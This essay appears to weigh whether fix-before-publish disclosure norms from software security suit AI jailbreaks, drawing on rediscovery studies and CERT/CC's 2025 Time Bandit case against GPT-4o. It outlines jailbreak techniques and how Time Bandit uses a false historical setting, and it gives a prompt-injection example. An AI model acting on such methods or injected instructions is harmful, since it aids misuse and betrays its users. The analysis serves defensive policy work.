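# Disclosing AI jailbreaks after a fix: does the software practice carry over?

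## How software flaws are reported and published, and what a jailbreak is

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way of handling a newly found security flaw in software. The finder reports the flaw privately to the product's maker, who gets some time to repair it before the details are published. Security researchers call the flaw a vulnerability, the repair a patch, and the agreed period of silence an embargo.

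AI companies now also receive reports of jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces output the developer meant it to refuse. Some jailbreaks can help people do serious harm, so it matters whether the same sequence of private notice, fix and public report (the fix-before-report sequence) would also reduce the misuse of AI models. It might, or it might do little more than delay when people outside the company learn of the problem. The answer depends on how the sequence works for software and on how closely a jailbreak resembles a software flaw.

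### From private report to installed patch

Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) give a full account of the process in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. They wrote it at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated disclosures since 1988.

The finder discovers the flaw. The vendor makes or maintains the product. A coordinator, if there is one, passes information between them and helps settle the timing. The user runs the product and has to install the patch. Householder and colleagues separate the finder from the person who files the report, and use "deployer" for whoever installs the patch, usually the IT staff in a company. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, a cloud provider is both vendor and deployer because the software runs on its own machines.

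Suppose a researcher finds that a doctored document can take over any computer that opens it in a certain office program. She writes to the vendor's security address. A good report includes the exact version of the program, a way to reproduce the flaw (often a short piece of code, called a "proof of concept"), what an attacker could do with it, and any date on which she plans to publish, such as the date of a conference talk. The vendor's staff then try to reproduce the flaw, since some reports are mistaken and others describe problems the vendor already knows about. If they confirm it, they decide how urgent it is, often using a standard severity score. Engineers write and test a patch, and the researcher may check that it works. The vendor releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice listing the affected versions and what users should do. The researcher may also publish her own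 account. Finally, users install the patch.

The last step is installing the fix. Householder and colleagues distinguish a product from its instances because a vendor can repair the product while thousands of running copies stay open to attack. Project Zero, a team of Google researchers who search for serious flaws in widely used products, calls the delay between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". Willis (2025), writing for the team, pointed to an earlier delay that most people overlook. A maker of phone chips may have a fix ready before the phone makers who use the chip have built it into their own updates, and until they do, phone owners have nothing to install.

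The steps do not always come in this order, and some repeat. If twenty vendors use a component with a flaw, each may need to confirm it separately. Reasons to bring in a coordinator include the involvement of many vendors, an inexperienced finder, a dispute between the parties, and a flaw that affects important infrastructure.

Most of this process depends on goodwill. Householder and colleagues cite a survey from a US Commerce Department process on disclosure. In it, 92% of researchers took part in some form of CVD, but 60% named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Seventy percent expected regular updates on their report, and many who gave up on the process did so because they heard nothing. Only 15% expected a payment. Householder and colleagues also urge vendors not to demand non-disclosure agreements, arguing that many finders will then not report.

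### Full disclosure, non-disclosure and the compromise

CVD is a compromise between two simpler policies. Under full disclosure, the finder immediately publishes all the details of a flaw. The main argument for this is that users cannot protect themselves from a danger they have not heard of, and a vendor may not fix a flaw without public pressure. Under non-disclosure, only a small circle ever learns of the flaw. Defenders of this policy can point out that publishing flaws helps attackers, who might never have found many of them on their own.

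Full disclosure leaves every user exposed from publication until a patch arrives. Non-disclosure works only as long as nobody else finds the same flaw, and Householder and colleagues observe that someone else can find it and may keep quiet about it. They cite earlier research showing that neither extreme is best for society. CVD combines the two by keeping a flaw secret while secrecy protects users and then publishing it.

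CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also gives a practical reason for the compromise. Researchers who see no responsible channel that ends in publication often feel forced to go public on their own to push the vendor into acting. On this view, researchers stay in the process and accept the embargo because they can count on eventual publication.

An older name for the practice is "responsible disclosure". Householder and colleagues avoid the term because each side uses "responsible" for what it wants the other to do. Vendors think it irresponsible to publish a flaw that has no patch, while finders think it irresponsible to leave a flaw unpatched.

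### Deadlines

A vendor who could extend the embargo at will would have non-disclosure under another name. Finders and coordinators therefore set deadlines.

Since 9 October 2000, CERT/CC has published the flaws reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists (CERT/CC, 2000). The period can be shorter if attackers are already using the flaw, and longer if the repair requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would publish the flaws but continue to withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw.

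The distinction between revealing that a flaw exists and revealing how it works matters a good deal for jailbreaks, and Project Zero later took it further. In a trial that Willis announced in July 2025, the team began to state publicly, about a week after each private report, which vendor had received it, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. The team kept technical details secret until that deadline. It wanted to alert companies that build on the product so that they could ask for the fix. Householder and colleagues were warier of such early notices, because telling the public about a problem without advice on what to do can give attackers an advantage until a remedy arrives. The two positions are compatible if the notice is vague enough, but how vague it must be depends on the product.

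Project Zero's deadline became the best-known in the field. In a 2020 trial, the team published on day 90 whether or not the flaw had been fixed. In 2021 it replaced this with "90+30", which gave the vendor 90 days to release a patch and then gave users 30 days to install it before the details came out (Willis, 2021). In the examples in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the details came out on day 77 if the vendor patched on day 47, and on day 113 if it patched on day 83. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, the team published that day, unless the vendor had asked for a grace period of up to 14 days. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

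On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) set a flat deadline of 90 days from report to publication, falling to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Her main argument is that a patch shows which lines of code the vendor changed, and an attacker can work backwards from them to the flaw. With language models, this now takes so little time that she treats the gap between patch and attack as roughly zero. Thirty days of secrecy after the patch then protect hardly anyone and may leave users feeling safer than they are. Several finders, some of them hostile, are also more likely than before to find the same bug.

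Vendors objected to going straight to 30 days, so she did not. They said attackers would learn of unfixed flaws while vendors were still speeding up their repairs. Vendors might also fix a bug with a deadline before a worse bug without one, and some might decide they could never meet the date and stop trying.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. Anthropic makes the Claude models and uses them to look for flaws in other people's software. The policy covers those flaws but not jailbreaks of Claude. For reports from 1 January 2027, the company cuts its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It will also wait 30 days after a patch, instead of 45, before it shares full technical details. The reason is again rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw.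 When one model can find a bug, other models increasingly find it too.

The two policies agree on the direction, but Anthropic keeps a delay after the patch, which Silvanovich thinks no longer serves a purpose. Anthropic also allows less time for serious flaws, whereas Silvanovich sets severity aside because it doesn't affect whether an attacker will find a flaw. She is right about that, but severity does determine how much harm follows if an attacker succeeds, and a vendor with limited staff has to choose which flaws to fix first.

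Whether deadlines of any length make users safer is an empirical matter, and the software record offers some evidence on it.

### What CVE does

Public advisories usually carry a label made up of "CVE", a year and a number. The label comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public programme that gives each known software flaw an identifier, so that a vendor, a newspaper and a hospital's IT department can be sure they are talking about the same one. The programme does not require a fix to come before a report, though people sometimes credit it with that rule. Several hundred organisations, many of them vendors, assign identifiers for products within their remit. The programme calls these organisations CVE Numbering Authorities.

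The CVE Program's current requirements are in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026. The programme neither follows nor requires any particular disclosure policy, though it lists an embargo as a common element of such policies. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available.

The timing rules tie a CVE record to the flaw's public disclosure. An authority can assign an identifier while the flaw is still secret, but must cancel it if nobody ever discloses the flaw. Once the authority has made the identifier public, it must publish the CVE record within 72 hours, and preferably within 24. Another public account of the flaw must already exist or appear at the same time as the record. Authorities should also update a record when a fix becomes available, which implies that a record need not wait for one. Disclosure can come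 before the fix, after it, or when no fix is expected.

The order in which flaws are fixed and published comes from the norms in the CERT guide, the deadlines above and an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), which specialists know by its number, 29147. The standard covers how vendors should receive reports, what to put in an advisory and how to work with coordinators. Its stated goals include repairing flaws and giving users enough information to judge their risk. It prescribes no number of days. A disclosure timeline is an optional part of a vendor's policy, and according to the standard's introduction, no single fixed process could suit every case. ISO/IEC confirmed this edition in 2024 and has since marked it for revision.

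### What a jailbreak is

A chatbot built on a large language model answers requests in ordinary language, but its developer wants it to refuse some, such as requests for help building a weapon. Any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help is called a safeguard. Developers train the model itself to refuse, and many add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those classified as harmful. Developers may also monitor accounts for signs of abuse and close the ones that show it.

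A jailbreak gets past these measures through the wording or arrangement of the prompts. Common techniques include wrapping a request in fiction, disguising it in an unusual encoding, and spreading it over many harmless-looking messages. Some jailbreaks work for only a single question, but developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

A jailbreak can work without any malfunction in the program. In the earlier example of the office program, an engineer can find the faulty lines and correct them. A model's tendency to refuse comes from training and is spread across billions of numerical values, so there is no faulty line to find. The developer can train the model further, add or adjust a classifier, or block the people who use the jailbreak. Any of these may stop the exact prompt in the report but miss a reworded version. A jailbreak's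 residual success is the share of attempts using it, or close variants of it, that still succeed after a fix. For an ordinary software flaw, a good patch brings that share to zero or close to it.

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads. For example, a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page instructs the assistant to forward her email to a stranger. She is the victim of the attack. In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output, and the harm usually falls on someone who has never used the system. The two can overlap, since an attacker may use a jailbreak's wording in an injected instruction to overcome the model's training. A developer can defend against injection by limiting what the assistant may do with untrusted text, but defending against a jailbreak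 requires judging the paying customer's own request.

AI products also contain ordinary bugs. If a faulty access check lets one customer read another's conversations, the model may be working correctly, and developers can fix the bug by changing normal code. CVD applies to such a bug as it would to one in a banking site.

ISO/IEC defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions that violates an explicit or implicit security policy. Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability depends on whether the developer's rules on refusal are a security policy or rules about content. The answer also affects whether a jailbreak can receive a CVE identifier.

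### The conditions behind the sequence

Fixing software flaws before disclosing them makes sense because five things are usually true of such flaws, though each has exceptions even in software.

1. People can identify the flaw. Finder and vendor need to agree on what the flaw is, and later on whether it has gone. The CVE Program separates one vulnerability from another by asking whether a vendor could fix each independently, and it lets an authority treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability. In practice agreement can take work. Silvanovich describes repeated exchanges with vendors over whether a bug counts as fixed, and her new policy no longer makes publication depend on the answer.

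2. A fix exists, or will within a reasonable time. An embargo buys time for a repair, and if no repair is possible it buys only delay. Software has its hard cases: Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors, and Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical specifications.

3. The fix reaches users. A patch that nobody installs protects nobody, and its release may tell attackers where to look. Here AI models divide sharply. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change its safeguards for all users at once, and the patch gap disappears. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, and its developer cannot change the copies that people have already taken.

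4. Few others know of the flaw in the meantime. Secrecy protects users only from attackers who have not found the flaw for themselves. The shorter deadlines of November 2026 rest on the judgement that this condition is weakening for software. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in an embargo, which is why her schedule comes down in stages.

5. Publication helps defenders more than it helps attackers. A company that reads an advisory can install the patch, switch off the affected feature or change to another product. CERT/CC gave advice of the last kind in 2004, when it told people to use a different browser, and it caused a controversy. With online services the benefit is less obvious, because users have nothing to install. Householder and colleagues note that operators often repair cloud services and websites in place and that no public disclosure follows. The nearest software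 relative of a hosted AI model is therefore a product for which the final step of the sequence has frequently not happened. The CVE Program now recommends disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. For a jailbreak, those people might be rival developers whose models share the weakness, or businesses that have built products on the model.

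## What the software record shows about publishing after a patch

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the vendor and lets users protect themselves, but attackers also learn what they can exploit.

Whether publishing a flaw only after it is fixed is a good compromise depends on how much faster vendors act when a flaw is public, how many more attacks follow publication, and how often attackers would have found the flaw on their own. Researchers have measured all three for ordinary software, though mostly on different sets of flaws.

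### Publication and the speed of patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws, to study how quickly vendors patched. Disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source vendors.

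But Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which they think may reflect CERT/CC's closer contact with vendors and the value of its analysis. If so, a competent private process also speeds up repairs, and publication explains only part of the improvement. They measured how quickly vendors patched flaws, not how many users installed the patches or whether fewer people were harmed.

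Earlier research gave conflicting answers about how vendors react to disclosure. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, a 2004 working paper by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, set out to test how disclosure affects both attackers and vendors. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) reported that this paper and one by Cavusoglu and Raghunathan reached opposite conclusions about whether patches promptly follow full disclosure.

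Bilge and Dumitras also observed that vendors give priority to flaws that are public or about to become public. A deadline pressures the vendor to fix a flaw before a known date, while attackers have still learned nothing from the disclosure. The 29-day figure is for instant disclosure, so we can't use it to work out how much of that gain a credible deadline would deliver by itself.

### Attacks before and after publication

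Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at Symantec, used the anti-virus company's records to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has publicly disclosed it. These attacks are hard to study because nobody knows to look for them while they are happening.

The two researchers began with publicly known flaws in Windows and in programs that run on it, and used Symantec's public descriptions of viruses to find malicious software that exploited each one. They took the digital fingerprints of those malicious files from the anti-virus records, then searched for them in a history of files downloaded on 11 million real computers since February 2008. If a malicious file had appeared on someone's computer before the flaw it exploited became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

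They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and for 312 days on average. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The attacks on the other three were very large. Attackers had used one of these, a flaw in Windows shortcut files that the Stuxnet worm also exploited, against about 1.5 million machines before it became public.

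After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw. The number of different malicious files exploiting the flaws rose by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras also looked at flaws that had no zero-day attack but that criminals exploited later. For 42% of those, the first exploits appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

A few attackers quietly used a flaw for a long time before it was published, and many more used it at once afterwards. This is the best evidence in the software record for keeping a flaw secret until there is a patch, but it has several weaknesses.

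- The "before" figures count downloads and the "after" figures count anti-virus detections. Some of the increase may come from the change of instrument, though hardly a factor of 100,000.
- The records show attempted attacks. After a patch comes out, many attempts hit machines that are no longer vulnerable, so harm will have risen less than the number of attacks did.
- Vendors usually release a patch on the day of disclosure or soon after. Bilge and Dumitras therefore could not separate what attackers learned from the announcement from what they learned from the patch.
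- The method missed attacks through websites, attacks hidden in documents, and malicious files that change their own form. It failed to find 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts already knew about. All the computers belonged to Symantec customers, who may be more careful than most people.

Even a doubling of attacks, the smallest increase Bilge and Dumitras saw, can make immediate publication worse for users than private disclosure. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to patch a flaw in private and 31 days if the finder published immediately, a difference equal to the 29-day gain that Arora and colleagues measured. Publishing spares users 29 days of exposure, but every attacker knows about the flaw for the remaining 31. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, publication leaves users worse off if it multiplies that rate by more than 60/31, or about 1.9.

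This calculation is crude, since people who have been warned can switch off a feature or stop using a product. It also assumes that some attackers already know about the flaw. If none do, 60 days of silence do users no harm, and the case for waiting is much stronger. If attackers already use the flaw widely, publication adds little danger, which is why finders shorten the deadline so sharply for flaws under attack.

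Attackers also adapt to disclosure. The criminals who broke into the security company RSA in 2011 sent the file they used to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public, apparently to get what they could from it while it still worked. Bilge and Dumitras add that some buyers pay for exploits in instalments and stop paying once a patch appears. The prospect of disclosure therefore makes secret flaws worth less to the people who trade them.

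### How a patch reveals the flaw

A vendor can keep its advisory vague, but it has to release the patch. An attacker can then compare the old version of the program with the new one to see what changed. Suppose the new version of the office program from the earlier example checks the length of a picture's title before copying it into memory, and the old version does not. The attacker now knows that an overlong title will probably break the old version. He builds a document with such a title, tests it on an unpatched machine, and adjusts it until it gives him control of the machine. With open-source software he can skip the comparison, because the project publishes the changed lines.

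This was true well before language models. By 2008, Brumley and colleagues had shown, in a paper that Bilge and Dumitras cite, that a computer could generate some exploits automatically from patches. Releasing a fix therefore in effect discloses the flaw to anyone with the skill to read the patch. After that, users are protected only if they install the patch before an attacker can build the exploit.

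The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) gives an idea of how long exploits used to take to build, based on the records of a private group of professional exploit developers. Once the group had found a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a fully working exploit. 71% of exploits were ready within 31 days, though one took 955 days. These developers were working on flaws they had discovered or bought, so the times for someone working from a patch could differ. Still, a delay of a few weeks between a patch and the full technical details made sense when skilled people needed weeks to build an exploit.

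Developers also told Ablon and Bogart that a hint that some library contains a bug can be enough for a competent searcher to find it. When someone publishes one flaw, many researchers search the same part of the code for more. Announcing that a flaw exists can therefore reveal part of the method if it narrows the search enough. Naming a whole operating system reveals much less than naming a single component.

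### How often someone else finds the same flaw

How much an embargo protects users depends on the rate of rediscovery. The two best-known estimates appeared in 2017, and they measure different things.

Ablon and Bogart had information on more than 200 exploits that BUSBY had acquired between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. They then imagined the owner of a secret stockpile regularly discarding any exploits whose flaws had become public. The median share discarded was 5.76% if the owner did this yearly, 0.87% if every 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public, although a quarter last less than 18 months.

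In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked instead at flaws that people had reported to vendors, and counted how often a second, independent party reported the same flaw before it became public. Their data covered more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In Chrome, 195 of 1,798 records had at least one valid duplicate, and in Android 77 of 352 did.

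| Study | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | A privately held flaw became public within 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same, within a year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | A second party reported the flaw before it was public: OpenSSL | 3.4% |
| Herr and colleagues | The same: Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | The same: Firefox | 14% |
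| Herr and colleagues | The same: Android | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | The same: all four together | 12.7% |

The figures from Herr and colleagues are the corrected ones. In July 2017 The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported their original estimate of 15% to 20% within a year, which still turns up. The researchers had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database, but many of those labels marked repeat reports from a single person or from Google's own automatic testing system. After checking by hand, they lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points and published a revision in October.

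Part of the gap between the two studies comes from who was searching. People who report to vendors often use the same automatic testing tools and look at the same popular products, so their findings overlap. BUSBY's developers were looking for flaws that would stay secret, and may have searched in other places and used other methods.

Neither team could count the people who find a flaw and tell nobody, and they matter most to an embargo. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart would have recorded the flaw as undiscovered. They acknowledge this, and think the overlap between two secretive groups could be higher or lower than their figure. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes the same objection and adds that the dataset is small and may be unusual. (The VEP is the process by which the US government decides whether to reveal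 flaws it has found.) Herr and colleagues used reports as a stand-in for discoveries, so they also missed discoveries that nobody reported. They also got no data from Apple, Microsoft or Cisco.

In these studies, the chance of a second known finder during an embargo of ordinary length ranged from under 1% to about 22%. For most flaws, then, the first reporter was the only known finder before publication, and waiting for a patch was a reasonable risk.

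Herr and colleagues also found that, for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. If that pattern holds generally, cutting a disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 would still leave most rediscoveries inside the embargo. The true share is probably lower, because a second finder has little reason to report a flaw once the patch is out, and the count therefore misses late rediscoveries.

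### What AI changed in 2026

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the web security company Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online store that let anyone complete a purchase without paying. The store told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand concluded that people using language models were finding the same bugs at nearly the same time. He asked how many others had found the flaw and kept quiet, if ten honest people had reported it before him.

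Anand then tried working from a patch. The makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, had just fixed several flaws. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Anand gave the changed code to a language model and had a working exploit half an hour later. The exploit could only knock a test application offline, which is easier than taking control of a machine, but half an hour is still far less than the 22 days that BUSBY's professionals typically needed.

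Anand argues that a 90-day disclosure window depends on four assumptions: the finder is probably alone, anyone else who finds the flaw will take a while, the vendor has a head start on the patch, and attackers need days or weeks to reverse-engineer the patch once it is out. He thinks all four no longer hold.

His example for the vendor's head start comes from Linux. In late April the team Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found with an hour of AI scanning, and attackers were using it within days. About a week later the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo on a related flaw, Dirty Frag, with the organisations that distribute Linux, so that they could prepare patches together. Within hours outsiders published the same kind of flaw, before any distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

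Anand picked these cases because they were vivid. One store with eleven reporters can't give a rate to compare with the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues calculated from thousands of flaws. The store's flaw was also simple, and the company had known about it for weeks without fixing it. Fixing it promptly would have prevented most of the eleven reports.

Frequent rediscovery also doesn't mean that finders should publish sooner. If some attackers already have a flaw, silence protects users less. But publishing before a patch exists still informs all the attackers who don't have it, and the rise in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras recorded suggests there are many of them. Early publication is worth that risk if it makes the vendor repair the flaw faster or gives users a way to protect themselves. Otherwise, rediscovery is mainly a reason for vendors to repair flaws faster. Anand advises vendors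 to treat every critical flaw as an emergency from the moment the report arrives.

Anand's half-hour exploit does, however, support Silvanovich's decision to drop the 30 days of secrecy after a patch.

### Maintainers and the value of an embargo

The people who receive these reports were having a similar argument. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley 2026) to oss-security, a public mailing list for people who handle flaws in open-source software. He said he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

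He also worried about leaks. Operators of public AI services may train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw could help another user find it.

The next day Stanley gave practical reasons for making reports public immediately. His projects already capped embargoes at 90 days, but so many reports were coming in that people were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers under pressure were asking public AI services for help with flaws that were supposed to be secret. When a report is public, the whole community can work on the fix, not just a few exhausted volunteers.

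Colleagues had written to him in defence of embargoes. They said that some business contracts with AI companies promise that the model will not learn from a customer's data, and that new information takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the embargo. They also pointed out that AI searches take time and money, so saying that anyone could repeat one is close to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw.

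The six-month lag is a fair answer to the worry about leaks, as long as it lasts. The argument from cost is weaker, because such searches have been getting cheaper and attackers with a valuable target can afford them. Neither argument addresses Stanley's point about workload, which is that a secret process needs enough trusted people to run it, and his projects did not have them.

Stanley still accepted embargoes, but told colleagues to use them only when necessary and to be careful with public AI services in the meantime. Three weeks later Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, replied on the same thread that other maintainers facing similar floods seemed to share Stanley's view, citing the Linux kernel and three of the programs that run the internet's address system. Open-source projects have a special reason to take this view because their fixes are visible as soon as they are made,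 while a company that keeps its source code closed reveals less.

The workload was also the main subject of a forum that the CVE Program held on 30 July 2026, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many reports were duplicates or wrong, and participants could no longer judge a report's quality by its polished style. Sorting real flaws from false ones had become the main bottleneck, followed closely by repairs. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that overloaded suppliers might struggle to confirm flaws within the expected disclosure times.

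Others at the forum were less alarmed. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the number of CVE records is growing partly because more organisations report flaws, and that only a small fraction of them need urgent action. Robert Hansen, another speaker, said that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use. If they are right, many of the flaws that AI tools find would never have hurt anyone, and the danger of rediscovery comes mostly from a minority that is hard to identify in advance. The forum's polls can't settle this, because the respondents had chosen to attend and the organisers treated the polls as a trial run. Participants wanted better data and processes but reached no clear agreement on wider changes to the programme.

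### Shorter deadlines and the queue in front of them

Deadlines are getting shorter just as maintainers have less time for each report. The detailed terms in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* are meant to address both problems. The new limits are 30 days for flaws rated critical or high and 45 days for the rest. They apply to open-source software, and to closed software that Anthropic has permission to test.

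Anthropic may extend its deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress and asks for more time. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more. If a maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the deadline passes.

An early patch leads to earlier disclosure. Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 1 February 2027 and the maintainer patches it on 11 February. Anthropic would then aim to share details with defenders from 11 February instead of waiting until the 30 days end on 3 March. It would normally hold back the full technical account until about 13 March, 30 days after the patch. Given Anand's experiment, this delay probably does little against a capable attacker, but it may still deter people who rely on published exploits.

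Anthropic also promises to have a person check its reports, to suggest fixes where it can, and to agree on a pace with any project before sending it a large number of findings. Those commitments address the complaints at the CVE forum fairly directly. But pacing can add a long delay that the deadlines don't include. If Claude finds 200 flaws in a project whose maintainers can handle ten a month, the last report goes out more than a year and a half after the discovery, and the 30-day clock starts only then. In the meantime, someone else's model could find the same flaw while the maintainers don't know about it. Anthropic exempts flaws under active attack from the pacing, but the exemption helps only if someone notices the attack.

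### Findings that no vendor can patch quickly

All of these deadlines are set for repairs that take weeks or months. A weakness in a widely used encryption standard can take years to repair because thousands of products follow it. Experts have to agree on a replacement, vendors have to build it in, and users have to install it. Even then, an attacker may still be able to read encrypted messages they recorded before the repair.

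Anthropic and OpenAI faced a problem of this kind in December 2026. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to their findings, told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the National Security Agency wanted a pause, with any further work left to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement, dated 5 December, did not announce a pause.

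The companies thus disclosed that the findings existed but withheld the method. That is a sensible first step, since a 30-day or 90-day deadline would pass long before anyone could replace a standard. But an embargo with no end date has the same drawback as non-disclosure. Outsiders cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat, and the people who would have to replace the standard don't know how urgent the work is.

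In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is the rediscovery problem over a much longer period. In Ablon and Bogart's data, collected before models of this kind existed, under 1% of secret flaws had become public after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Whoever holds the cryptographic findings will probably have to give the people designing replacements enough detail to guide them, well before those replacements are in use.

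## Two jailbreaks coordinated by the CERT Coordination Center in 2025

In 2025 CERT/CC published two notes about jailbreaks, following much the same process it uses for software flaws. It contacted the vendors privately and waited some weeks before publishing. These cases are probably the closest thing to a direct test of the software disclosure process on AI models. They show how the process ran but not whether it reduced misuse, because CERT/CC published no figures on how often people used the jailbreaks before or after publication.

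### Time Bandit

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes the earlier case, which involved GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered through ChatGPT. David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, found the weakness in November 2024 while studying how the model makes decisions. He noticed that it had trouble telling what year it was. The jailbreak, called Time Bandit, builds up a historical setting over several messages to get answers that the model should refuse.

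Kuszmar tried to contact OpenAI first, according to an article by the security news site BleepingComputer, reprinted by Digitpatrox as *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*. He could not get through to anyone at the company, which referred him to Bugcrowd, an outside platform for bug reports. He thought the material too sensitive to give to a third party. Bugcrowd might not have helped anyway, since OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*. Kuszmar then contacted the FBI, CISA and other government agencies, which did not help either.

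In December BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI on his behalf. When it heard nothing, it sent him to VINCE, the online platform on which CERT/CC takes in and coordinates reports. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024, and this time the company responded. (CISA sponsors CERT/CC's notes, so Kuszmar had already been to the right agency without finding the right door.)

CERT/CC published its note on 30 January 2025. It had notified OpenAI 45 days earlier, which matches the default disclosure period in its policy for software.

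### What "mitigated" meant

CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had "mitigated" the vulnerability. The only support it gave was a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked the finder and said the company was always working to make its models more robust, but did not name any change to ChatGPT. In the note's vendor table, CERT/CC lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and reports having received no statement. Perhaps OpenAI answered by email and never filled in the form used for the table.

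When CERT/CC staff tried the jailbreak, ChatGPT repeatedly removed their prompt, told them it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC did not date the test, so it may have come before OpenAI's mitigation. But BleepingComputer's journalists saw the same behaviour around the time of publication, and the jailbreak still worked for them. The only countermeasure they could see was the deletion of prompts, though they allowed that there might be others. OpenAI told them it was still adding improvements and could not commit to a full fix by any particular date.

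SC Media also reported that the jailbreak still worked on the morning of publication, and heise online wrote in *ChatGPT* that it still worked after OpenAI's reply but needed a few small extra tricks. Both relied on BleepingComputer, so all three reports rest on one set of tests. Still, nobody has published a test with the opposite result.

On this evidence, "mitigated" meant that OpenAI had added some obstacles. Deleting a question does little good if the answer still appears. The deletion shows that some part of the system recognised the prompt as forbidden, and a provider could use that signal to close the accounts of people who keep trying. But the direct form of Time Bandit worked for people who had not logged in, so there was no account to close. Only a variant that used ChatGPT's web search required a login.

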